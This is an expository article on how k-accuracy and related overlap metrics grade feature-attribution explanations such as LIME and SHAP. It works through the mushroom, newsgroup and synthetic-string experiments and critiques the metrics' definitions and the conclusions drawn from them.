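# How k-accuracy and other overlap metrics score model explanations

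## What is compared when an explanation is graded

K-accuracy is a score for explanations of a classifier's decisions. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Many classifiers are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to answer, so researchers have built separate methods, called explainers, that list the parts of an input behind a particular decision. K-accuracy and other overlap metrics grade this list by comparing it with another list that the grader takes to be correct.

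One reason to grade explanations is that explainers can disagree about the same prediction. Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, trained a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, on a widely used dataset of 8,124 mushrooms. The dataset labels each mushroom edible or poisonous and describes it by 22 features, such as cap colour, smell and gill spacing. The random forest separated the two classes almost perfectly. Yalcin and colleagues then ran two popular explainers, LIME and SHAP, on the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms. LIME and SHAP ranked different features first for 1,527 of these mushrooms (39%), and their top two features differed for 2,744 (70%).

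The mushrooms and the classifier were the same throughout, so the differences come from the explainers alone. Yalcin and colleagues ask whether LIME, SHAP or both are correct. Both could be, since a foul smell and a certain spore colour might each indicate that a mushroom is poisonous. The records cannot show which is correct, because they do not mark the features that make a mushroom poisonous.

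Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In a second study, 24 data scientists looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

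### What an explainer produces

The prediction is the class that the classifier outputs for an input. It can differ from the true label, which is the class the input really belongs to. LIME and SHAP explain the prediction, so if a classifier wrongly calls an edible mushroom poisonous, they list the features that pushed it towards "poisonous".

Their output is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as distributing credit or blame among the features. Usually, a positive number means that the feature supported the predicted class, and a negative number means that it counted against that class. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. Sneezing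 and headache count towards that prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a limited number of features to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and uses the feature weights as the attributions.

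*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one by one, and credits each feature with the change in the expected prediction when it is revealed. Because that change depends on which features came earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

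For example, suppose a classifier uses only smell and spore colour, and its average predicted probability of "poisonous" is 0.5. For one mushroom, learning the smell first raises the probability to 0.9, and learning the spore colour then raises it to 1.0. In the other order, the spore colour raises it to 0.7 and the smell then raises it to 1.0. Smell therefore adds 0.4 in one order and 0.3 in the other, while spore colour adds 0.1 and 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of 0.35 for smell and 0.15 for spore colour. These add up to 0.5, the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for this mushroom. With 22 features there are more than four million subsets, which is why SHAP software usually uses shortcuts.

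Does this make SHAP the right one? There is an argument that it does. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME and SHAP explanations have the same form, a base value plus one term for each feature. They also prove that only the Shapley values meet three conditions at once:

- the terms add up to the prediction;
- a feature missing from the input gets zero;
- if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or just as much, its attribution does not fall.

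LIME sets its weighting by rule of thumb and in general violates at least one of them.

But the proof leaves open what it means for a feature to be missing. A missing feature can be filled in with values from other inputs, using either any of those values or only ones that fit the features already revealed. Sarpong and Commey point out that these choices yield different Shapley values unless the features are independent of one another, which mushroom features are not. In their view, asking which of two explainers is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. A grader can avoid this problem by using a reference explanation, a set of features taken as the right answer, as a standard that belongs to neither explainer. Whether that standard is relevant has to be argued separately.

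### From numbers to a set of features

LIME's attributions are the coefficients of a fitted linear model, whereas SHAP's add up to a prediction. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that such values are not directly comparable. They instead compare the top-ranked features, typically the first five to ten.

Turning a list of attributions into a set is simple enough: sort the features by attribution, keep the first k, and throw the numbers away. The number k is the explanation length. The sorting, though, hides a decision. Say an explainer gives a mushroom these attributions (again invented) towards "poisonous":

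| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Smell | +0.35 |
| Cap colour | −0.20 |
| Spore colour | +0.15 |
| Gill size | +0.05 |

Krishna and colleagues sort features by magnitude and ignore the sign. With k = 2, that gives smell and cap colour, whereas sorting from the most positive number down gives smell and spore colour. If the reference explanation lists only features that indicate the mushroom is poisonous, the explainer loses a point for cap colour under the magnitude rule, even if cap colour did make the classifier more likely to predict "edible". A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced the set.

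The set also leaves out the order of the features and the differences between their attributions. Smell counts the same whether its attribution is 0.35 or 0.16. An explainer that gives every feature a number can fill the set for any k, even if the last few features contributed little.

Krishna and colleagues compare two explainers by counting the features that their top-k sets share and dividing by k. This measures only agreement, and two explainers can agree and both be wrong. K-accuracy instead compares one explainer's top k features with a reference explanation. It is the share of those k features that are in the reference, computed only for inputs that the classifier correctly assigned to the positive class (here, poisonous). Any score that compares an explanation with a reference in this way is an overlap score.

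### The explanation, the model and the label

The mushroom records don't show what the classifier relied on, but an example from Ribeiro and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, LIME's explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a classifier could do very well by relying on it.

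Three sets of words are easily confused here: the words LIME listed as its explanation, the words the classifier used to reach its prediction, and the words that make the post one about atheism or Christianity, which are roughly those a person would cite if asked. LIME's words and the classifier's words probably coincide in this case, and neither set has much to do with religion. The training counts support the view that they coincide, although they show only that "Posting" was a useful cue, not that the classifier used it for this post.

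Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model used to reach its prediction. Tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model. The features a complex classifier uses cannot be read from it directly, so these tests work indirectly, for instance by deleting the features the explanation names and checking whether the prediction changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

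Overlap scores such as k-accuracy compare the explanation with the features that determine the true label. They use the classifier only for its predictions, which determine which inputs are counted. If the reference for the newsgroup post consisted of religious words, an explanation listing "Posting", "Host" and "Re" would score zero, even though those words may accurately describe what the classifier was doing. An explainer that listed "God" and "church" would score well but would hide the defect that Ribeiro and colleagues found.

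Plausibility is agreement with what people consider good reasons. Researchers can measure it by asking people to mark the words or regions that justify a label and scoring how much the explanation overlaps with them, or by showing people the explanation and asking how convincing they find it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives an example of how explanations can be plausible without being faithful. A text generator learns from explanations that people wrote, then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. These will tend to sound right, but nothing in the generator's training makes them reflect how the model decided. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations carry legal consequences.

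A low overlap score can therefore mean either that the explainer misdescribed the model or that it correctly described a model that relies on the wrong things. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that people who inspect explanations by eye have the same difficulty, because they cannot tell with confidence whether the explainer or the model is at fault for an unexpected explanation. If two explainers are run on the same model, as in the mushroom comparison, any difference between their scores must come from the explainers. But the more faithful explainer may not score higher, and in the newsgroup case it would probably score lower.

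### Where the reference comes from

*Unifying VXAI* is a survey of automatic ways to evaluate explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 articles, with a last database search in January 2025, and kept the 362 that proposed a new measure or variant. They sorted these measures into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 publications, or nearly a third of the total, contains measures that compare explanations with a reference that comes with the dataset. The second largest, with 75, contains faithfulness tests that remove or restore features in order of their attributions. Half of the groups have five publications or fewer. These counts show how often researchers have proposed each kind of measure, not how often anyone uses it.

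The survey divides the group of 119 by where the reference comes from. In 50 of the publications, it comes from the process that generated the data. The researcher writes the rule that assigns the labels and so knows which features matter for each input. The label may be a function of a few columns in a table of random numbers, or depend on shapes that a program draws into an image. Some researchers plant a trigger in the input that flips the classifier's prediction, and the trigger is then the right answer. The survey's online version, kept by the German research centre DFKI, lists the paper by Yalcin and colleagues among these 50. Yalcin and colleagues generated datasets with known right answers because the mushroom records had none.

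The other 69 publications take their references from people. Sometimes annotators mark the features they consider relevant. In other cases, researchers reuse annotations made for a different purpose, such as the box around the dog in a photograph, assuming that a good explanation of "dog" should fall inside it.

Dembinsky and colleagues treat scores against human references as measures of plausibility, and scores against generated references as measures of fidelity, their word for faithfulness. The second classification is questionable because a rule for generating labels describes the data, while fidelity concerns the model. They state the assumption needed to connect the two, which is that if the model predicts accurately, its reasons match the intended ones. The newsgroup classifier is a counterexample, since it was 94% accurate but relied on header words. However, its training data contained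 an accidental shortcut, and someone who builds a dataset from scratch can try to leave only one way to reach the right label. Dembinsky and colleagues call this the ideal and add that synthetic datasets do not always achieve it.

A much smaller group in the survey, with 12 publications, avoids the assumption. In these studies, researchers explain a model that is simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula, and take the reference from the model itself. They can calculate the result exactly as they would an overlap score, but it measures faithfulness because the reference lists what the model uses. The test covers only these simple models, which hardly need an explainer.

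## How k-accuracy is defined and computed

Two of the three researchers who introduced k-accuracy had graded explanations in a simpler way a year earlier. *Explainable AI for Classification using Probabilistic Logic Inference* (Fan, Liu and Henderson, 2020) presents Direct, a classifier that explains its own predictions. To explain a positive prediction with k features, Direct picks the set of k features in the input that, taken alone, makes a positive label most probable. On records of Titanic passengers, Direct and SHAP chose the same feature for 75% of the passengers when k = 1. The correct feature for each passenger is unknown, so Fan and colleagues built four datasets in which the correct features are known.

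### Matching a hidden seed

These datasets contain strings of 10 or 12 digits, and each digit has 4 or 8 possible values. Each dataset has a seed, a random string of the same length. A string is positive if it matches the seed in exactly five places, and negative otherwise. In the dataset with ten digits and four values, the seed is 3232411132. The string 3133421242 matches it in the first, third, fifth, seventh and tenth places, so it is positive. Changing the ninth digit from 4 to 3 adds a sixth match and makes the string negative.

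An explanation names k digits of a positive string. Its accuracy is the number of named digits that match the seed, divided by k. Fan and colleagues give two examples with k = 5 (dots mark the digits that the explanation leaves out):

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3232411132 | 3232411132 |
| String | 3233112143 | 3244341112 |
| Explanation | 323··1·1·· | ·2···411·2 |
| Accuracy | 5/5 = 1.0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

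In example B, the explanation includes the 4 in sixth place, where the seed has a 1. It leaves out the 3 in first place, which matches the seed.

The average accuracies were high throughout (each cell gives Direct's first, then SHAP's):

| k | 10 digits, 4 values | 10 digits, 8 values | 12 digits, 4 values | 12 digits, 8 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 vs. 1 | 1 vs. 0.996 | 1 vs. 0.993 | 1 vs. 1 |
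| 2 | 1 vs. 1 | 1 vs. 0.995 | 0.982 vs. 0.980 | 1 vs. 0.990 |
| 3 | 1 vs. 0.996 | 0.997 vs. 0.972 | 1 vs. 0.973 | 0.998 vs. 0.977 |
| 4 | 0.995 vs. 0.993 | 0.980 vs. 0.967 | 0.997 vs. 0.942 | 0.975 vs. 0.929 |
| 5 | 0.972 vs. 0.962 | 0.976 vs. 0.951 | 0.901 vs. 0.856 | 0.964 vs. 0.918 |

Direct did at least as well as SHAP in all 20 comparisons, though never by more than 0.055. Both did worst at k = 5, where SHAP scored between 0.856 and 0.962. This is what one would expect, because a positive string has exactly five matching digits. With k = 1, any of the five will do, while with k = 5 the explainer has to find them all. (Naming digits at random would average 0.5 on the ten-digit strings, whatever the value of k.)

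### The 2021 definitions

The seed gives a right answer only for strings built around a seed. Yalcin and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply more widely. They treat every input as a string of fixed length in which each position is a feature, so that a mushroom becomes a string of 22 letters. Their definitions build on one another:

- A **substring** is a copy of the string with dots in place of some symbols. For example, ·01· is a substring of 0011 and stands for "the second feature is 0 and the third is 1". The symbols that remain need not be next to each other.
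- An **explanation** of a positive string is any of its substrings.
- An explanation is **correct** if every string in the dataset that contains it, in the same positions, is positive.
- A **k-explanation** is a correct explanation with k symbols, not counting the dots.

A correct explanation is therefore a sufficient set, at least within the dataset: once these features have these values, the label is positive whatever the other features are. Yalcin and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of six strings:

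| Positive | Negative |
|---|---|
| 11111 | 00100 |
| 00111 | 00001 |
| 10011 | 10000 |

For the string 00111, the explanation ··111 is correct because the only strings that end in 111 are 00111 and 11111, and both are positive. The explanation 00··1 is not correct, because it also fits the negative string 00001. Likewise, for the string 10011, 1··11 is correct, but 100·· is not, because it also fits 10000.

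For k-accuracy, a correct explanation serves as the reference. Yalcin and colleagues define the score as the number of alphabet symbols that are in both the reference and the explainer's k features, divided by k. This cannot be what they mean. The alphabet of a binary string has only two symbols, 0 and 1, so no explanation could score above 2/k. With k = 8, which they use in their own experiments, the highest possible score would be 0.25. An explanation could also earn credit for a 1 in the wrong place. The formula makes sense if it counts positions instead:

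k-accuracy = (number of positions in both the explanation and the reference) / k

Comparing positions is enough, because both substrings come from the same string and must have the same values wherever they overlap. Suppose the reference for 00111 is ··111 and the explainer selects the first, third and fourth digits, giving 0·11·. Two of the three selected positions are in the reference, so the k-accuracy is 2/3.

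The term "k-explanation" has a similar problem, because it is used in two senses. By definition, a k-explanation is always correct, but Yalcin and colleagues also say that each positive string in the example has ten 3-explanations, which is the number of ways to choose any three of five digits, correct or not. The term must also cover incorrect explanations in the definition of k-accuracy, since otherwise there would be little to grade.

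### Why only positive strings

The definitions apply only to positive strings. Yalcin and colleagues argue that a string is positive because it contains certain core features and negative because it lacks them, so all the features of a negative string together explain its label, rather than any particular ones. K-accuracy also leaves out positive strings that the classifier got wrong, to separate the explainer's mistakes from the classifier's.

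An example in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) fits this argument. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of two features is 1. When both features are 1, either one is enough to explain the output, but when both are 0, the explanation needs both.

But this asymmetry comes from the rule, not from the difference between positive and negative labels. If a positive label required both features to be 1, a single 0 would explain a negative label, and explaining a positive one would take both features. In the six strings above, too, one digit is sufficient for a negative label, because all three negative strings have a 0 in fourth place and none of the positive ones do. Leaving out the negatives is reasonable for datasets in which some pattern makes a string positive, such as those Yalcin and colleagues generate, but not for classification in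 general.

### Correct explanations with low scores

A more serious difficulty is that a string can have many correct explanations, while k-accuracy uses one of them as the reference. In the six-string dataset, a 1 in fourth place is sufficient for a positive label, so any explanation that includes the fourth digit of a positive string is correct. For 00111, eight of the ten possible sets of three digits are correct explanations. Take ··111 as the reference again and compare two explanations:

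- 00·1· is correct, and it shares one position with the reference, so it scores 1/3.
- 00··1 is incorrect, and it also shares one position with the reference, so it also scores 1/3.

Two correct explanations can have no position in common, as with 111·· and ···11 for the string 11111. An explainer that names the last two digits scores 0 if the reference is 111·· and 1 if the reference is ··111. K-accuracy therefore measures how closely an explanation matches a chosen reference, not whether it is correct by the 2021 definition. In the generated datasets, the grammar that produces the strings also supplies one reference for each positive string. Yalcin and colleagues prove that this reference is correct under certain conditions on the grammar, but they do not prove that it is the only correct explanation.

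A correct explanation also doesn't have to be short. Yalcin and colleagues point out that the whole string is always a correct explanation of itself, unless the dataset contains the same string with two different labels. If a grader used the whole string as the reference, every explanation would score 1, because any k digits of a string are in the string. The definition of k-accuracy allows this, but in practice the choice of reference again prevents it.

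The 2020 seed study shows how much the choice matters, because its references are not correct explanations under the 2021 definition. The five matching digits of 3133421242 also appear in 3133421232, which has a sixth match and is negative. If all ten-digit strings are possible, the only sufficient set for a positive string is the whole string, because the number of matches could fall to four if a matching digit were left open and rise to six if any other digit were.

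This casts doubt on the score of 0.8 in example B. The explanation lost a point for naming the 4 in sixth place, but that 4 is part of why the string is positive. If it had been a 1, like the seed's digit, the string would have had six matches and a negative label. The seed is still useful as a reference because the matching digits matter more. Changing a matching digit to any of its three other values makes the string negative, whereas only one of the three possible changes to a non-matching digit does so. It is therefore reasonable to want an explainer to rank the matching digits first, but the 2021 definition of correctness does not account for degrees of importance.

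### Anchors and abductive explanations

Yalcin and colleagues describe their idea of a correct explanation as similar in spirit to anchors, which the team behind LIME proposed three years earlier. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a rule that holds for the input and is sufficient for the classifier's prediction with high probability. Suppose a classifier labels the review "This movie is not bad" positive. To test whether "not" and "bad" form an anchor, one keeps these two words, replaces the others with random words of the same grammatical type, and runs the classifier on the results. If the prediction stays positive for at least 95% of these altered reviews, the two words are an anchor.

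The search for an anchor adds one condition at a time and estimates from samples whether the rule has reached 95%. Among the rules that pass, it picks the one that applies to the most copies. A rule that spells out the whole input always passes but applies to almost nothing else, so the search returns it only if no broader rule passes. Some predictions need long rules. When a classifier gave a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000 a year, for example, the anchor used nine of his twelve features. The length of an anchor therefore depends on the prediction, whereas k-accuracy scores every explanation at the same length k.

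*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) defines an abductive explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees the classifier's prediction for every possible combination of the other features, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. The name comes from abduction in logic, the search for hypotheses that entail an observation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the connection formally.

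To find such an explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues translate the classifier into logical constraints, start from the full set of features, and try to drop each one in turn. A solver, a program for reasoning about constraints, checks whether any input that matches the remaining features could get a different prediction. If none could, they leave the feature out; otherwise they put it back. A single pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, as Marques-Silva (2023) explains in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*.

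The three notions differ as follows:

| | Correct explanation (2021) | Anchor | Abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the features fix | The true label | The prediction | The prediction |
| Inputs that count | Strings in the dataset | Altered copies of the input | All possible inputs |
| Exceptions | None | Up to 5% | None |
| Superfluous features | Allowed | Discouraged | Ruled out |

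Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) note in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* that without the ban on superfluous features, the full set of features would trivially qualify, as it does under the 2021 definition.

Whether an anchor holds depends on which inputs count. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) checked anchors against all possible inputs. In one example, a classifier labels a pit viper a reptile, and the anchor is that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the original dataset meets all four conditions, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. On two of the five datasets, more than 99% of the anchors failed for some possible input, and on two others more than 80% did. This does not refute the 95% claim, since a rule with one exception among millions of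 inputs also counts as a failure here, and many of those inputs could never occur in reality.

The 2021 definition has the opposite weakness because it checks only the strings in the dataset. Cooper and Amgoud define a dataset-based explanation in the same form, with the classifier's predictions in place of the true labels, and give an example where it fails. Their classifier outputs 1 if the first two of four features are both 1, or if the last two are. In their sample of six inputs, the second feature is 1 whenever the first is, so the first feature alone passes as a sufficient set, although it would fail on the input 1000. Similarly, the fourth digit in the six-string example would no longer be sufficient if 00010 were added to the dataset as a negative string.

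Dataset-based explanations can contradict each other. Suppose we explain that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations may hold for every animal in a dataset, but they conflict for a platypus, which does both. Dataset-based explanations are easier to test, though, because testing one takes a single pass through the data, while testing an explanation against all possible inputs is intractable in general. Yalcin and colleagues also have some protection against gaps in the data, because they show that if a grammar is unambiguous, meaning it can produce each string in only one way, a string's reference stays the same in every dataset generated from that grammar with the same settings.

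Counting every combination of feature values is not obviously better, because some combinations are impossible, such as an unmarried husband. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted rules such as "a husband is married" from the data and ignored any input that broke them. For one kind of classifier on a census dataset, the smallest abductive explanations shrank from an average of 7.46 features to 3.65.

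A shorter explanation is not always more informative. Yu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if at least two of three features are 1. For the input 1, 1, 0, the abductive explanation is the two 1s. But if the third feature is 0 only when the other two are 1, then the 0 alone is sufficient, even though it is the only value that counts against the output. The same could happen under the 2021 definition, because a sufficient set has to occur with the label but doesn't have to cause it.

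Even with these refinements, an input can have more than one correct explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a model that takes two whole numbers and outputs 1 if either is positive. For the input 3 and 2, each number is an abductive explanation by itself. Asking for the smallest abductive explanation, as *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) does, doesn't help, because both have one feature. If a grader picked the 3 as the reference and the explainer named the 2, the k-accuracy would be 0. A grader could instead score an explanation against every abductive explanation for the input and keep the best result. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) already works with the complete set, but k-accuracy uses one reference per input.

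## The string experiments with SHAP and LIME

Yalcin and colleagues generate their own data so that every positive string has a reference. A program creates strings from a grammar and records which symbols made each positive string positive. The researchers wanted the label to depend on a subset of the features, in positions that change from string to string. They considered a rule such as "positive if feature 2 is above 50" too simple to represent real classification tasks.

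In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) had already tested LIME on data generated from equations, but their inputs had only three to five features. LIME includes all the features when there are so few, so they compared the coefficients and their order instead of the selected features. Most of the strings in the 2021 experiments have 20 to 35 symbols, so an explainer can select many wrong ones.

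### Writing strings with a grammar

A grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols. Yalcin and colleagues illustrate their method with a grammar that uses capital letters as placeholders:

| Placeholder | Can become |
|---|---|
| S | BB, NN or nothing |
| B | TT, YY or nothing |
| N | TY, YT or nothing |
| T | 11 or 00 |
| Y | 01 or 10 |

Terminal rules, such as T → 00, turn a placeholder into digits. To write the string 11000000, the program starts with S, replaces it with BB, and then replaces each B with TT, which gives TTTT. The first T then becomes 11, and the other three each become 00.

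A string is positive if the program used the same terminal rule more than t times to write it, where t is a threshold the researcher sets. With t = 2, the string 11000000 is positive because the program used T → 00 three times. The reference is the six zeros that this rule produced, ··000000. The string 11000110 is negative and has no reference, because the program used each terminal rule once, to write 11, 00, 01 and 10.

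Algorithm 1 in the 2021 paper builds a whole dataset in this way from a grammar, a string length and a threshold:

1. Write a random string of the required length, starting again if the replacements do not come out at that length.
2. List the terminal rules that the string used more than t times.
3. If there are any, label the string positive and store all the symbols they produced as its reference.
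4. If there are none, label the string negative and store an empty reference.
5. Repeat until there are enough strings and the two classes are balanced, or until the program has run for too long.

Yalcin and colleagues prove that a grammar of this kind exists for any set of strings, which would include the mushroom records. However, the grammar in their proof has a separate rule for each string. Writing a string then takes one use of one rule, so no string could pass the threshold and all would be labeled negative. The proof therefore doesn't show that such a grammar can reproduce the labels in a real dataset.

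### When the reference is a correct explanation

By Theorem 1, every reference is a correct explanation if the terminal rules all produce different symbols and all produce the same number of symbols. An explanation is correct if it is sufficient for a positive label within the dataset.

The example grammar meets both conditions because its terminal rules produce 11, 00, 01 and 10. Any eight-digit string from this grammar splits into four pairs, and each pair shows which rule produced it. Deriving a string that ends in six zeros takes at least three uses of T → 00, so the string must be positive.

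If the rules produced different numbers of digits, this argument would fail. For example, when t = 2, six zeros in a row could come from three uses of a rule that writes 00, which is enough for a positive label, or from two uses of that rule and two of a rule that writes a single 0, which is not enough.

Even when the conditions hold, the reference may not be the only correct explanation. In the example grammar, the number of equal pairs (11 or 00) in an eight-digit string is always even. The string 11000001 has three, so it cannot occur. The first seven digits of 11000000 are therefore enough to determine its label, and all seven are needed. But if an explainer named these seven digits, k-accuracy would count the two 1s as mistakes.

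The experiments did not always meet the conditions of Theorem 1. Many used strings of 25 or 35 binary digits with t = 8. If all terminal rules produced blocks of the same length, that length would have to divide 25 or 35. With blocks of five or more digits, no string could be positive, because at most seven blocks fit in a string and a positive label takes nine uses of one rule. With blocks of one digit, there can be only two rules, one for 0 and one for 1. One digit then appears at least 13 times in any string of 25 or more digits, so every string would be positive. Since these datasets contained both classes, Theorem 1 cannot apply to them. Their references may often be correct anyway, but the theorem does not guarantee it. For lengths 20 and 30, blocks of two digits would satisfy the theorem's conditions, although Yalcin and colleagues do not say whether they restricted their random grammars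 in this way.

### The experiments

Yalcin and colleagues expected both classification and explanation to be harder for more complex datasets. They define G-complexity as the number of rules in the grammar, not counting rules that replace a placeholder with nothing. The example grammar has a G-complexity of 10. The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a given string. G-complexity doesn't require the shortest description, so one dataset can have several values. For example, Yalcin and colleagues show that one grammar can generate n strings with 2n rules, while another generates the same strings with 3n rules.

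In each experiment, they trained a random forest of 100 trees on 80% of the strings and tested it on the other 20%. They then computed the k-accuracy of SHAP and LIME with k = 8, or k = 6 for strings of length 20. They set t equal to k, so every reference has more than k symbols and a perfect score is always possible.

| What they varied | Datasets | SHAP's average lead over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strings | 1,000 to 5,000 strings from grammars with 40 rules | 26% |
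| String length and G-complexity | Lengths 20 to 35 and G-complexities 20 to 60, with 100 grammars per setting and 10,000 strings per grammar | 37% |
| G-complexity, with a larger alphabet | Strings of length 25 with four symbols instead of two | 49% |

The leads are presumably relative to LIME's score. Yalcin and colleagues show the scores themselves only in graphs.

When they increased the number of strings, the forest classified better and SHAP's k-accuracy rose, but LIME's stayed about the same. When they increased the G-complexity, all three got worse. The table gives the correlations between G-complexity and average performance:

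| Correlation of G-complexity with | Length 20 | Length 25 | Length 30 | Length 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −0.88 | −0.76 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
| SHAP's k-accuracy | −0.97 | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.88 |
| LIME's k-accuracy | −0.92 | −0.91 | −0.53 | −0.45 |

They measured classification by AUC, the probability that the forest gives a random positive string a higher score than a random negative one. Averaged over the four string lengths, AUC had a correlation of 0.62 with SHAP's k-accuracy and 0.46 with LIME's.

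From these results, Yalcin and colleagues conclude that explanations are more accurate when classification is more accurate, that SHAP is more accurate than LIME, and that explanations become less accurate as datasets become more complex.

### Accuracy and complexity

The correlations with AUC are weak evidence that better classification leads to better explanations, because G-complexity varied across the datasets and could have affected both. If two quantities are linked only through a third, and the relationships are linear, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the third. For SHAP at length 20, that product is −0.88 × −0.97, or about 0.85. Averaged over the four lengths, it is 0.82 for SHAP and 0.61 for LIME, which is higher than the reported correlations. The comparison is rough, since the table uses averages over many grammars and averaging tends to strengthen correlations,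 but complexity alone could plausibly account for the whole link between AUC and explanation quality.

The experiment that varied the number of strings is better evidence because the grammars all had 40 rules. More strings improved both the forest's AUC and SHAP's k-accuracy, probably because the forest learned more of the rule that sets the labels. LIME's k-accuracy barely changed as the same forests improved, so the conclusion seems to hold for SHAP but not for explainers in general.

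The link between complexity and SHAP's k-accuracy is strong at every length. LIME's is much weaker for longer strings. Part of the decline may have nothing to do with the explainers, though. A grammar with few rules has to reuse them often, so its references may cover more of each string, and then even a poor explainer would score well. Without the scores of a random explainer, which Yalcin and colleagues do not report, we can't tell how much this matters. (On the string 11000000, naming digits at random would average 0.75.)

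### SHAP's lead over LIME

SHAP beat LIME in every setting that Yalcin and colleagues tried, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear what SHAP was better at, because the references come from the grammar, not from the forest. An explainer that described the forest correctly could lose points, as in the newsgroup example. This is most likely where the forest's AUC was low.

The comparison also involved just one version of SHAP. Yalcin and colleagues used TreeSHAP, which computes attributions from the structure of the trees, because earlier work had found it better than KernelSHAP, the version that works for any classifier. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so it had less information. Sampling noise may have hurt it as well. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran KernelSHAP and LIME repeatedly on a random forest that predicts income,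 and LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run. (Noise lowers k-accuracy only if it changes which features are in the top k.)

We also don't know whether the results would carry over from random forests to other classifiers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP explanations across 24 datasets for pairs of models that made the same predictions. In more than a third of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. SHAP's k-accuracy on the strings could therefore have been quite different with another equally accurate classifier.

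### Later comparisons

Later tests on generated data did not always favour SHAP. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposed a new explainer and compared it with SHAP, LIME and two others on three tasks, each with 5,000 inputs, 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score, and apart from some random noise, the label is the class with the highest score. The tasks differ in how the features determine these scores:

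- In the linear task, each score is a weighted sum of the same five features.
- In the sparse nonlinear task, the scores combine sines, squares and products of five features.
- In the interaction task, the scores are built from products of two features, with six relevant features in all.

Katakam trained a neural network on each task and, as with k-accuracy, graded only explanations of correct predictions. The reference gives each feature's contribution according to the formula that generated the labels. Top-k precision is the share of the explainer's top k features that are also among the top k in the reference, where k is the number of relevant features. Katakam also measured how much of the total attribution went to irrelevant features:

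| Task | Top-k precision: SHAP | Top-k precision: LIME | Irrelevant share: SHAP | Irrelevant share: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.801 | 0.915 | 0.160 | 0.172 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.409 | 0.619 |
| Interaction | 0.478 | 0.367 | 0.496 | 0.629 |

LIME had the highest precision of all five explainers on the linear task, as expected, since it fits a linear model. It came last on the other two tasks, and its 0.367 on the interaction task was not far above the 0.30 that random choices would average. The string datasets resemble the nonlinear tasks, because a symbol helps make a string positive only if the same rule has produced enough other symbols. SHAP's lead on the strings is therefore consistent with Katakam's results, but it doesn't show that SHAP would also do better on simpler data.

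The low precision on the nonlinear tasks may be partly due to the reference. In the sparse task, each class's score depends on only two or three features, so the reference top five for a given class must include features that contribute nothing, and even a perfect explainer would have no basis for selecting the same ones.

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) generated data for which they could calculate the true Shapley values. For a neural network, SHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.810 with these values, compared with 0.711 for LIME and 0.004 for random attributions. This test favours SHAP by design, because SHAP tries to estimate Shapley values and LIME does not.

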